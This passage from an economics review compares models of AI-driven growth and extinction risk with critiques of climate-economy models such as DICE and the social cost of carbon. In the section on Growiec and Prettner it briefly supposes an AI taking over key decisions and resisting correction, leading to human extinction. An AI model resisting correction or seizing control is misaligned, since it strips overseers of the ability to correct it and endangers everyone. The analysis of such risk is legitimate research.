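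The 7.1 percent in the table follows from that ceiling. At an η of 2, if a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum well-being, and even infinite income could add only the remaining seventh. At Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway. AI therefore adds the other half, or 7.1 percent of the maximum, and the planner will not accept an extinction risk above 7.1 percent to get it.

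The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. Jones's planner discounts future well-being by 2 percent a year, of which 1 percentage point is a person's annual chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5 percent and raises the value of the future by a third. The planner would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction for that alone, with no gain in income. Most of the jump from 5 to 29 percent in the table comes from this assumption about medicine, so the lower figure is more appropriate for a reader who doubts that AI would double life expectancy.

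A lower discount rate can raise or lower the accepted risk. When Jones gives more weight to future generations, with η at 2, the risk accepted for a singularity that doesn't lengthen lives falls from 7 to 3 percent, because more is at stake. If the singularity does lengthen lives, the accepted risk rises from 30 to 91 percent. Jones holds birth rates constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow ever larger, and the planner counts the well-being of the extra people.

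### Extinction now, later or by degrees

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares several ways in which AI could end humanity after taking over the most important decisions. An AI with the wrong goals might cause extinction immediately. An AI that starts with the right goals might resist correction when circumstances change and cause extinction decades later. The side effects of rapid growth might raise the danger a little every year. In each case the planner chooses between growth of 1.75 percent with people in charge and much faster growth under AI.

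The table gives results for AI growth of 30 percent a year and a ρ of 3 percent. Growiec and Prettner regard an η of 1.5 as realistic.

| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accepted risk of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Earliest accepted date, if extinction is certain | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
| Highest accepted risk of extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% immediate risk | any | 1.2% | none |

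If the risk keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, the planner with η = 1.5 never chooses AI. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should develop such an AI only if it is almost completely safe, and that the world spends far too little on reducing the risk.

At an η of 2, Jones's planner accepts a risk of about 5 percent for 10 percent growth, while theirs accepts a risk of 0.001 percent for 30 percent growth. This gap comes from the level of consumption at which they assume life is no better than death, and their view of AI cannot explain it. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. For someone living on $47,000 a year, it would be one dollar a year, which is too little to live on, although they describe it as the minimum needed to survive.

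This choice makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption when η is 1.5, compared with Jones's value of 6 years. Putting Jones's value into Growiec and Prettner's formula changes the accepted risk of immediate extinction as follows.

| η | Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

At an η of 1.5, the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction also moves from 196 years to about 63. The claim that AI must be almost completely safe therefore depends at least as much on the value of a life-year as on η. A limit of 8 or 16 percent would still rule out AI for anyone who shares the more pessimistic estimates of the danger.

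At an η of 2, Jones's value implies that life on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, is worse than death. Billions of people live on less and clearly want to go on living. The formula cannot match both what Americans pay to avoid danger and how much poor people value their lives, which is a reason to distrust it at incomes far above or below today's.

In Growiec and Prettner's model, too, the effect of patience depends on η. Lowering ρ from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the accepted risk of immediate extinction from 34 to 88 percent when η is 1, but lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08 percent when η is 1.5. Well-being has no ceiling when η is 1, so fast growth brings enormous distant rewards, which a patient planner values more. An η of 1.5 puts a ceiling on well-being, and slow growth eventually gets people close to it, so a patient planner has little reason to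 risk extinction for faster growth.

### Whether standing still is safe

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, compares risky AI with a world in which nothing else can go wrong. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, question that comparison. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist, and a society that stopped developing technology would live with them indefinitely. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 percent.

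In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly existential risk depends on the level of technology and on how much consumption a planner gives up for safety. Early on, people are poor and the planner gives up nothing, so the risk rises as technology advances. Later, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, and the planner spends enough on safety to bring the risk down. They call the resulting hump an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets. If technology advances faster, humanity spends less time on the hump, so its total risk falls.

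The outcome again depends on η. If η is above 1, the yearly risk falls quickly enough that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If it is 1 or below, people always want to keep too much of the extra consumption for themselves, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The same high η that makes Jones's planner wary of AI thus makes growth protective here.

The benefit is modest in their own example. With an η of 1.5, a ρ of 2 percent and a present risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead in all technologies raises this chance by 0.7 percentage points. A one-off extinction risk of more than about 1.1 percent from the jump itself would outweigh that gain. Most of the risks that Jones's planner accepts for faster growth are higher than this, so the argument supports speed only if AI development itself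 adds little danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this possibility separately as transition risk, the danger that comes from developing a technology rather than having it. Faster progress may raise or lower the total transition risk. If every new technology is a separate gamble with fixed odds, speed doesn't change the total, because humanity takes the same gambles, only sooner. Their result also assumes that all technologies speed up together, but AI could advance hacking or the design of diseases faster than the defences against them. And if safety policy follows a fixed timetable instead of responding to technology, faster progress can reduce the chance of survival to zero.

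In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2025 version, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, a society does not have to choose between consumption and safety.

### Interest rates as a forecast

The Ramsey rule also implies that people who expect to be much richer, or dead, will lend only at a high real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to infer investors' expectations about AI. With a ρ of 1 percent and an η of 1, growth of 1 percent a year implies a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. A yearly chance of extinction raises ρ and so the interest rate. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative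 AI is unlikely to arrive in that time or financial markets are badly wrong.

Share prices are a much less clear signal. Extinction would make shares worthless, and the companies that build powerful AI might not be publicly traded or might not keep their profits. Expectations of faster growth also have an uncertain effect, because if η is above 1, the discount rate rises by more than profits do and average share prices could fall.

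Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by about half a percentage point on average. Expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates in any test, so other factors clearly matter a lot.

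If that half a point measures η, it creates a problem for the papers on extinction. An η of 0.5 puts no ceiling on well-being, so Jones's planner would accept almost any risk of extinction for a singularity. Growiec and Prettner cite studies that mostly put η above 1. Chow and colleagues don't rely much on their exact figure, and other influences on interest rates may distort it. The formula also uses one number for both how people spread consumption over time and how they weigh a risk of death, which may not be equal. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this and suggest a more general formula that separates the two.

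Low real interest rates are good evidence that investors do not regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but only weak evidence that they consider it impossible. If investors see a 10 percent chance that growth will be 15 percent a year for the next ten years, and otherwise expect 2 percent, the ten-year real rate rises only from 5 to 6 percent, assuming a rate of time preference (ρ) of 1 percent and a coefficient of risk aversion (η) of 2. With an η of 0.5, it rises from 2 to 2.5 percent. A 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade would also add about one percentage point.

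Shifts of a point or less are also hard to attribute to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve officials about the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. One governor argued that recent fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing the natural rate down strongly.

Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term bond yields typically fell after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts, though greater uncertainty would also lower yields. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces this fall, which it puts at 1.5 percentage points in total. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download.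 With both kinds of release included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero. These results rest on a few dozen events, too few to support strong conclusions about what investors believe.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the theoretical objection that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth consists largely of new products that people value highly, an extra dollar may mean as much to them later as it does now, so they would have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues accept this exception but point out that the risk of extinction would still raise rates.

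Interest rates also depend on who will own AI capital. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that a household's share of future AI income depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households that lend money fall behind in the competition for capital, so one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with 3 percent without that competition. A second paper by Maresca, described in Blockworks's financial newsletter, finds the opposite effect. Workers who cannot buy risky assets save heavily before they lose their wages, and the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. Until economists know which kind of household sets the rate, a low rate is compatible with very different beliefs about AI.

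### Facts and ethical judgements

Better evidence could settle some of these parameters, but others depend on what people think is right.

| Parameter | What evidence could show | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and extinction risk with AI | How likely each outcome is | None |
| Gains in life expectancy | How far AI reduces deaths | How to weigh longer lives against future births |
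| Value of a year of life | What people pay to avoid danger | Whether humanity's survival is worth more than the lives of those now alive |
| η | How people save and insure themselves | How much a gain to richer people should count |
| ρ | How impatient people are about their own future | Whether to count people less because they are born later |

Evidence about private choices does not necessarily apply to public ones. A person who saves little may be impatient about their own old age without believing that their grandchildren matter less. Economists had the same argument over climate policy, where Nicholas Stern chose a very low ρ on ethical grounds and William Nordhaus preferred rates closer to those seen in markets.

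How to value population growth is an equally important judgement. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, a ρ of 3 percent becomes an effective discount rate of 2 percent for a planner who cares about total well-being, but stays at 3 percent for one who cares only about the average person. The choice depends on whether additional people make the world better, which data on saving or wages cannot settle.

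Jones's planner is also indifferent between a 10 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people consider extinction far worse, since it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Growiec and Prettner add that individuals can accept more danger than a species can, because their children may survive them. Studies of dangerous jobs put a price on a single death, so applying that price to extinction requires an ethical judgment.

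Even if economists could measure everyone's η, someone would have to decide whose to use. Growiec and Prettner expect a few politicians and company heads to make the decision, and think such people are unusually willing to take risks. In Jones's model, replacing a planner whose η is 2 with one whose η is close to 1 raises the accepted risk from 5 to 35 percent without any new information about AI.

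## What critics found in climate-economy models

Economists were arguing about ρ, η and how much weight to give unlikely disasters in climate policy long before anyone put AI into a growth model. Much of that argument concerned the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model (DICE), which William Nordhaus built in the early 1990s. Nordhaus, who also looked for signs of a singularity in American data, shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate.

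### How DICE puts a price on carbon

DICE joins a standard growth model to a simple model of the climate. Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024), in *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, use its 2023 version to explain how such models work. Each period runs through the same steps:

1. Capital, labour and technology produce output, Y, by the Cobb–Douglas formula. Technology improves along a path that the modeller sets in advance.
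2. Production releases carbon dioxide (CO2). Emissions equal e · (1 − μ) · Y, where e is the CO2 released per dollar of output and μ is the share of emissions that countries prevent.
3. Some of the CO2 passes into the oceans, and the rest stays in the air and warms the planet.
4. Warming destroys a fraction of output. In Nordhaus's 2018 version this fraction is 0.00227 · T², where T is the warming in degrees Celsius since before industrial times. The loss is about 2 percent of output at 3 degrees and 8 percent at 6.
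5. People pay for the emission cuts and divide what remains between consumption and investment.

In climate-economy models, a planner like the one in GATE chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions. The best-known result is the social cost of carbon, the value today of all the future damage that one more ton of CO2 will do. The planner cuts emissions until preventing another ton costs as much as the damage that ton would cause, so the social cost of carbon is also the best carbon tax.

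A rough calculation shows where the number comes from. Suppose the world has warmed by 3 degrees and produces $100 trillion a year. Each trillion tons of CO2 adds about 0.45 degrees, so by the 2018 formula one more ton does about 61 cents of damage a year. If warming stays at 3 degrees and output grows by 2 percent a year, the yearly damage grows at the same pace, and

social cost of carbon = 61 cents ÷ (discount rate − 2 percent)

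The sum is $20 at a discount rate of 5 percent, $61 at 3 percent and $123 at 2.5 percent. It grows without limit as the rate approaches 2 percent.

DICE is a cost–benefit model, which weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the benefit. The other main type, as *Expanding the possible* explains, is the process-based model, which represents energy, farming and land use in detail, sometimes down to the technologies that people adopt each year. Modellers usually set a target, such as a limit on warming, and the model finds a cheap way to meet it. Well-known examples are MESSAGE, GCAM and REMIND. According to *Assessment of mitigation strategies as tools for risk management under future uncertainties*, 30 integrated assessment models were used for the 2014 report on cutting emissions by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. A model that starts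 from a target does not need a damage function, so most of the criticism below applies only to cost–benefit models.

### Pindyck's case against the models

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, criticised climate-economy models in 2013 and 2017. He argued that modellers can choose inputs such as the discount rate almost freely, and can therefore get nearly any social cost of carbon they like. He also argued that the damage function had no basis in theory and hardly any in data, and that the models were no help in assessing catastrophes, which he thought mattered most. In his view, the equations and computer code give an impression of precision that the evidence does not support. According to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, he concluded that the models are nearly useless for policy.

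A comparison of two damage functions supports him on the second point. Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proposed an alternative to Nordhaus's formula that adds a term rising very steeply with temperature. The table shows the share of output lost under each.

| Warming | Nordhaus (2018) | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 degrees | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 4 degrees | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| 6 degrees | 8.2% | 50% |

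The two formulas give almost identical results for warming below 2 degrees. The world has not yet warmed more than that, so records of past damage cannot be used to choose between them. At 6 degrees, one formula gives a mild recession and the other gives the loss of half the economy.

Pindyck still supported a carbon tax because a catastrophe is possible. He suggested asking experts how likely extreme outcomes are and how much emission cuts would reduce them. Their answers would also be guesses, but everyone could see that.

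### Stern and Nordhaus on the discount rate

In 2006 the British government published a review of climate economics by Nicholas Stern. Stern called for large and immediate emission cuts, while Nordhaus used his model to recommend small cuts at first and larger ones later. Both men used the Ramsey rule, but with very different inputs.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
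| η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption per person | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years | $25 | 41 cents |

The last row applies each discount rate for the whole century, which overstates the gap somewhat because Nordhaus's rate falls as growth slows. To isolate the effect of discounting, Nordhaus put Stern's ρ and η into DICE and left the rest of the model, including the climate science, unchanged. The best carbon tax for 2015 rose from about $35 to about $360 per ton of carbon, or from roughly $10 to $100 per ton of CO2.

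Stern argued that the only ethical reason to count future people less is that they might never be born, so his ρ of 0.1 percent represents a small yearly chance of human extinction. Nordhaus, who wanted the discount rate to match market returns, pointed out that the rate also depends on η. With growth of 2 percent, a ρ of 0.1 percent and an η of 2.7 give the same 5.5 percent rate that he used, so a reader can accept Stern's argument about future generations and still arrive at Nordhaus's policy.

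### Weitzman on unlikely disasters

Both sides of that dispute worked mostly with central estimates of warming and damage. Weitzman argued in 2009 that the worst cases could outweigh everything else, depending on how fast probability falls as severity increases.

If η is 2, the loss of well-being becomes about ten times as large each time consumption falls to a tenth of its previous level. If each step is also twenty times less likely than the one before, it adds half as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. But if each step is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much as the last, and the total has no limit. Statisticians call the second kind of distribution fat-tailed. Weitzman concluded that with a fat tail the planner would pay almost anything to avoid the risk, a result he named the dismal theorem. He recommended thinking of climate policy as insurance.

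Nordhaus objected that this result holds only under special conditions, and that countries can learn about the danger and cut emissions faster if it grows. The infinite total also depends on letting consumption fall to zero. A lower limit on consumption makes the total finite, but the answer then depends on where the modeller sets it, as Weitzman accepted. Growiec and Prettner's results on extinction depend on a similar lower limit.

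Catastrophe matters a great deal even with thin tails. In one version of his estimates, Nordhaus put the chance that 3 degrees of warming would shut down a major Atlantic current at 0.6 percent, and the resulting loss at 30 percent of world output. The expected loss is 0.18 percent of output, but with the high risk aversion he assumed, people would pay 1 percent to avoid the risk, which is about half of his total damage estimate for 3 degrees.

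### How economists estimated the damage

Pindyck complained that the damage function had little basis. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) examined the original studies to assess that basis.

Nordhaus made the first estimate of losses from warming in 1991 by sorting the American economy by exposure to the weather. He classed about 3 percent of output as highly sensitive, 10 percent as moderately sensitive and 87 percent, including manufacturing, trade, finance and government, as hardly affected. He calculated that 3 degrees of warming would reduce income by a quarter of a percent, then raised the figure to about 1 percent to cover everything he had left out, an adjustment he called ad hoc. Of 18 later studies that the IPCC cited in 2014, 11 used the same method.

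Keen and colleagues object that floods and fires also damage factories, that people cannot work in cities too hot to live in, and that manufacturing needs energy, crops and minerals from outside. The last objection implies that these inputs are weak links. Agriculture is only about 4 percent of world output, but a large fall in harvests would do far more economic damage than one would expect from that share.

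A second group of studies compared incomes in places with different climates today and treated the differences as the effect of warming. When Keen and colleagues tried this with American states, temperature explained only about 10 percent of the variation in income. Alaska and Maryland are about equally rich despite their different climates, but both can buy grain from Iowa, where the harvest may also fail if the whole planet warms.

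Nordhaus also surveyed 19 people, mostly economists, about the loss from 3 degrees of warming by 2090. Their answers ranged from nothing to 21 percent of output, with a median of 1.9 percent. The natural scientists' estimates were about 30 times as large as those of the economists who worked outside environmental economics.

The sharpest exchange was over tipping points, at which part of the climate changes abruptly or irreversibly. Nordhaus justified his smooth formula by citing a survey led by Timothy Lenton, which he read as finding no critical tipping point within 300 years below 3 degrees of warming. Lenton, a co-author of the 2021 critique, replies that Nordhaus confused how long an ice sheet takes to melt with when its melting becomes unstoppable. Economists have since added tipping points to DICE, which raised its social cost of carbon more than eightfold.

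Keen and colleagues then increased the damage coefficient 77-fold, so that warming of 2.3 degrees destroyed 98 percent of output. Consumption fell below $400 per person a year, but the economy eventually returned to exponential growth. It always does in DICE, because the workforce and its productivity grow along fixed paths regardless of the climate. DICE therefore cannot be used to judge the risk of collapse. In the same run, however, the planner stopped all industrial emissions at once, with a carbon price above $500 a ton. The model's mild policy recommendations came from mild damage estimates, which other researchers can replace.

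In *Recalibrating Climate Risk*, published in February 2026, Jesse Abrams and two co-authors from the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker consulted 68 climate scientists from 12 countries through a survey and workshops. The scientists thought that economic models understate the damage from climate change, and by more as warming approaches 2 degrees. Heatwaves, floods and droughts do most of the harm, but they barely change the global average temperature that the models use. GDP can rise after a disaster because rebuilding counts as output. Carbon Tracker recommends that modellers publish ranges instead of a single best estimate and state where their models break down.

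According to Altiorem's summary, *Recalibrating climate risk* recommends a range of 44 to 88 percent for the output lost at 3 degrees of warming, compared with 2 percent in some earlier models. Climate scientists know far more than economists about heat and rainfall, but they have no special knowledge of how firms and trade would adapt. The new range relies on judgement about temperatures that no modern economy has experienced, so Pindyck's objection applies to it too.

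Growth data offer a partial check on severe estimates of climate damage. *When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026) started from the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts, which do not account for unusual weather, and tested whether adding the losses implied by various damage functions for 2011 to 2019 made the forecasts more accurate. The best functions reduced the forecast error by up to 6 percent. The most severe ones implied that some economies should have shrunk when they had grown. That counts against those functions for the near term, but the test covers only about one degree of warming and cannot show what happens at three.

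Nordhaus's own estimate of the loss at 3 degrees of warming fell from 2.5 percent of output in the 2008 version of DICE to 2.0 percent in 2018, then rose to 3.1 percent in the 2023 version, which he wrote with Lint Barrage. Howard and Sterner (2025), in *Methodology Matters*, note that economists still get a wide range of results when they combine the published studies statistically.

### Testing the growth model on past data

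Earlier critics of DICE had concentrated on its climate and damage components. Millner and McDermott (2016), in *Model confirmation in climate economics*, tested its model of economic growth, the part economists trusted most. Growth also affects the discount rate through the Ramsey rule. Using data from 1870 to 2010, they examined how well the model would have predicted American growth in the twentieth century.

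Millner and McDermott fitted the model to one stretch of years and had it forecast the next, much as climate scientists test their models on past weather. They made the test easier by giving the model the actual size of the future workforce. When fitted to data from 1870 to 1920, the model tracked productivity well over that period but badly underestimated growth after the Second World War. The earlier data contained no sign of the post-war boom, and Millner and McDermott think economists in 1920 would have found the forecast perfectly reasonable.

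They then repeated the exercise for other starting years. For most of them, growth over the following 30 years fell outside the model's 95 percent range. The 50-year forecasts did well after the war and poorly before it. Errors over 30 years matter for policy because, under common settings, that period determines about half of DICE's social cost of carbon. Two more elaborate models, in which the economy drives technology, either could not be fitted to the data or gave wildly unstable forecasts.

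The test covers one model and one country, and the post-war boom was unusual. It still exposes a mistake that varying the inputs cannot reveal. Running a model thousands of times with different parameters shows the range of its answers, but if the equations are wrong, the true outcome may lie outside that range.

Millner and McDermott also give the best argument for DICE, which is that they could test it. Two rival models, PAGE and FUND, take their growth paths from outside scenarios, so nobody can test them this way. Much of the other evidence against DICE comes from running it, including Nordhaus's run with Stern's parameters and the 77-fold increase in damage. Because DICE's assumptions are written as equations, a critic can change one and measure the effect.

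Openness has also led to repairs. Simon Dietz and colleagues found in 2021 that most economic models had too long a delay between emissions and warming, which made their carbon prices too low and exaggerated the importance of the discount rate. Nordhaus and Barrage replaced the climate part of DICE in response. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that such progress, richer data and faster computing have weakened Pindyck's critique. This is true for the climate equations, but faster computers only solve a damage function more accurately and add no evidence about its shape at 4 degrees of warming.

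### The official American price of carbon

The US government has used a social cost of carbon since 2008 to decide whether rules such as fuel efficiency standards are worth their cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces how the estimate changed between administrations. The 2 percent figure comes from the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

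| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Dollars per ton of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, Obama administration | Worldwide | 2.5% | 50 |
| 2019, first Trump administration | United States only | 3% | 8 |
| 2019, first Trump administration | United States only | 7% | 1 |
| 2021, Biden administration | Worldwide | 2.5% | 89 |
| 2023, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Worldwide | 2.5% | 140 |
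| 2023, EPA | Worldwide | 2% | 230 |
| 2023, EPA | Worldwide | 1.5% | 380 |

The 2010, 2021 and 2023 figures are for emissions in 2030. The 2010 figure is in 2007 dollars, the 2019 figures are in 2016 dollars and the rest are in 2020 dollars, but inflation explains little of the spread.

The discount rate and the choice to count only damage inside the United States account for most of the variation in US government estimates of the social cost of carbon. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent cut the 2019 estimate to an eighth, and counting only domestic damage divides an estimate by about seven. New science had a smaller effect. Between 2021 and 2023, updated climate models, damage studies and growth projections raised the estimate at a 2.5 percent discount rate by 57 percent. Lowering the rate from 2.5 to 1.5 percent multiplied the updated estimate by 2.7.

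The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) averages the results of three damage functions. At any given discount rate, the highest result is at most 19 percent above the lowest. But the EPA warns that its estimates leave out many kinds of damage, in effect valuing them at zero, and probably understate the total. Close agreement among the three functions doesn't show that the estimates are complete, because the functions can share the same omissions.

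In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the interagency estimates of the social cost of carbon and disbanded the group that produced them. That May Jeffrey Clark, the White House's acting head of regulation, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) not to put a dollar value on emissions unless a law plainly requires it, and said he expected few or no such cases. The guidance revoked the Biden-era value of $190, the EPA's figure for 2020 emissions at a 2 percent discount rate, according to Chemnick's *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (2025). The administration has since repealed the 2009 endangerment finding, which had underpinned federal emission rules for more than 15 years, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* In 2026 the federal government therefore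 has no standard price for carbon. States can still set their own, and New York's central value for 2020 emissions was $125, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity.

Clark's reasons overlap with those of the models' academic critics. He lists uncertainty about damage, growth and discount rates, and argues that dollar figures would mislead the public. Defenders of the models reply that policy needs some number, because an agency without one still has to decide on each rule. Suppose a rule would cost $500 million a year and prevent 10 million tons of emissions. The benefit is $2.3 billion at $230 a ton, $890 million at $89 and $80 million at $8. Leaving the emissions out of the calculation amounts to pricing them at zero, a value that none of Stern, Nordhaus or Pindyck defended.

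## Whether the same criticisms apply to AI growth models

Much of the dispute over climate-economy models was about a few inputs that modellers chose with little evidence. AI growth models have a counterpart to each of these inputs.

| Climate models | Values in use | AI growth models | Values in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output lost at 3 degrees of warming | 2% to 88% | Tasks that AI affects by 2030 | 20% to 50% |
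| Climate sensitivity | 3 degrees in DICE | β | 0.2 for chips, 3.1 for the whole economy |
| | | σ | 0.3 to 1 |
| Discount rate | 1.4% (Stern), 5.5% (Nordhaus) | Discount rate | 5% if growth is 2%, 31% if it is 15% |
| Extreme case | Consumption falls to zero | Extreme case | Output becomes infinite |

### From AI capability to automated tasks

AI growth models have a counterpart to the damage function, a step that converts AI capabilities into the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects. Pindyck's criticism of the damage function applies equally to this step. Korinek and colleagues choose the share for 2030 by hand, and GATE derives it from training compute, using a threshold that its developers admit has little evidence behind it.

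Past data can't settle either step because the alternatives differ only outside the range of those data. Nordhaus's and Weitzman's damage formulas diverge only at levels of warming higher than any on record. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios start from the same measurements in mid-2026, so data up to that date can't be used to choose between them.

Pindyck's remedy was to ask experts. Korinek and colleagues asked the public. In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult put five questions to 10,980 American adults:

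- When will AI be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional?
- For what share of the tasks AI can do will people use it at work?
- How much time does AI save on a task that suits it?
- Will AI do the work alone or alongside a person?
- How long will a worker displaced by AI need to find a job in a new occupation?

The eight tasks range from writing routine business emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Korinek and colleagues turned each answer into an input for their model. If someone expected AI to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, the researchers took this to mean that AI would do 71 percent of cognitive work, or 44 percent of all work.

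| For 2030 | Median | Middle half of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 44% | 20% to 59% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Time saved where people use AI | 36% | 9% to 64% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 47% | 25% to 65% |
| Resulting GDP above the path without AI | 8.6% | 3% to 19% |

Korinek and colleagues got the 8.6 percent in the last row by running the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions about 2030, then taking the median of the results. Putting the median answers into the model's equations instead gives about 11 percent, before allowing for unemployment.

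If the model is right, the survey shows that fairly ordinary expectations about AI imply fast growth, about 5 percent a year by 2030. Nobody asked respondents about GDP, so the survey does not show that they expect such growth. The result resembles the substantial scenario (8.3 percent) partly because Korinek and colleagues used that scenario's values for every input the survey did not cover, including σ, ε (the elasticity of capital supply) and the number of new tasks.

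The answers are also not good evidence about the technology. Of the respondents, 53 percent thought AI could already write routine business emails as well as a professional, but 19 percent thought it never would.

The results also depend heavily on how AI capability is converted into a share of tasks. Workers in cognitive occupations estimated how much of their own working time would go to tasks that AI could do about as well as they could by 2030. Their median answer was 27 percent, compared with the 71 percent implied by the list of eight tasks. As shares of all work, these are 17 percent, which is below the modest scenario's 20 percent, and 44 percent, which is close to the extreme scenario's 50 percent. People may underrate AI in the work they know best, or overrate it in work they know little about. Two reasonable questions put to the same people therefore lead to productivity gains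 that differ by a factor of about 2.6.

### Climate sensitivity, β and σ

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the CO2 in the air. Physics explains much of it, and scientists can check their estimates against temperature records and the climates of the distant past. Economists have nothing comparable for β or σ, whose past values may not hold once machines do most of the work.

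AI growth models also require more precise parameter values than climate-economy models do. If climate sensitivity were 4.5 degrees instead of 3, the loss from doubling CO2 would rise from 2.0 to 4.6 percent of output under Nordhaus's 2018 formula. That is a large error, but the economy would keep growing in either case. In the AI models, raising σ from 0.9 to 1 removes the ceiling on output, and raising β for software from 1 to 1.5 turns the six-year path to a singularity into an acceleration that eventually fades.

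This criticism is weaker for shorter-term forecasts. The choice of σ barely affects Korinek and colleagues' results for 2030, so critics of that forecast would do better to question the automation path.

### Infinite losses and infinite output

Weitzman's dismal theorem and hyperbolic growth both produce an infinite number because they extend a formula far beyond any data. A modeller can remove the infinity by adding a limit. In climate models this is a minimum level of consumption, and in AI models it is a fixed supply of land or a set of tasks that only people can do. The result then depends on where the modeller sets the limit.

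However, if η is above 1, even infinite income adds only a limited amount of well-being, while the loss as consumption falls to zero is unlimited. A small chance of explosive growth therefore cannot dominate a policy decision the way a small chance of ruin can. Human extinction is the closer counterpart to Weitzman's disaster, but most growth models, including Korinek and colleagues', leave it out.

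The dispute over discounting applies to only some AI models. *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that a model by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman inherits the Ramsey framework, which the article considers scientifically shaky. But forecasts of output, such as Acemoglu's four-factor formula and Korinek and colleagues' scenario model, often contain no discount rate. The objection is relevant to models that recommend a choice, such as an investment plan in GATE or limits on extinction risk in Jones's work. It is more serious there than in climate policy because the growth rates in the Ramsey rule differ much more.

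### Disagreement about growth itself

Users of DICE and many of its critics argue about the share of output that warming destroys. AI growth models differ in the growth rate itself, and errors in a growth rate compound. One extra percentage point of growth a year makes output twice as large after 70 years as it would otherwise be, the same factor by which Weitzman's formula reduces output at 6 degrees of warming.

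Economists could test Jones and Tonetti's model as Millner and McDermott tested DICE's growth model, by fitting it to data from 1950 to 1990 and comparing its forecast with data from the following three decades. They can't test the scenario model this way, because its main inputs describe a technology that few firms used before 2024.

Although the record is short, AI modellers can discover their mistakes much sooner than climate economists can, provided they state in advance which figures would count against their models. Another degree of warming will probably take decades to arrive, and nobody can observe the damage it does until then. AI use and productivity, however, change within months, and statistical agencies publish new figures every quarter.

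### Four ways to report uncertainty

The simplest method changes one input at a time. Korinek and colleagues do this for ε and for the rigidity of cognitive workers' wages, which is how slowly those wages fall when AI takes over part of the work. In the extreme scenario in 2030, rigidity has only a modest effect on GDP but a very large one on workers:

| Speed of wage adjustment | GDP above the path without AI | Cognitive wages compared with the path without AI | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
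|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 36.6% | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half of the gap closes each year (baseline) | 32.4% | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the gap closes each year | 29.2% | +2.8% | 24.0% |

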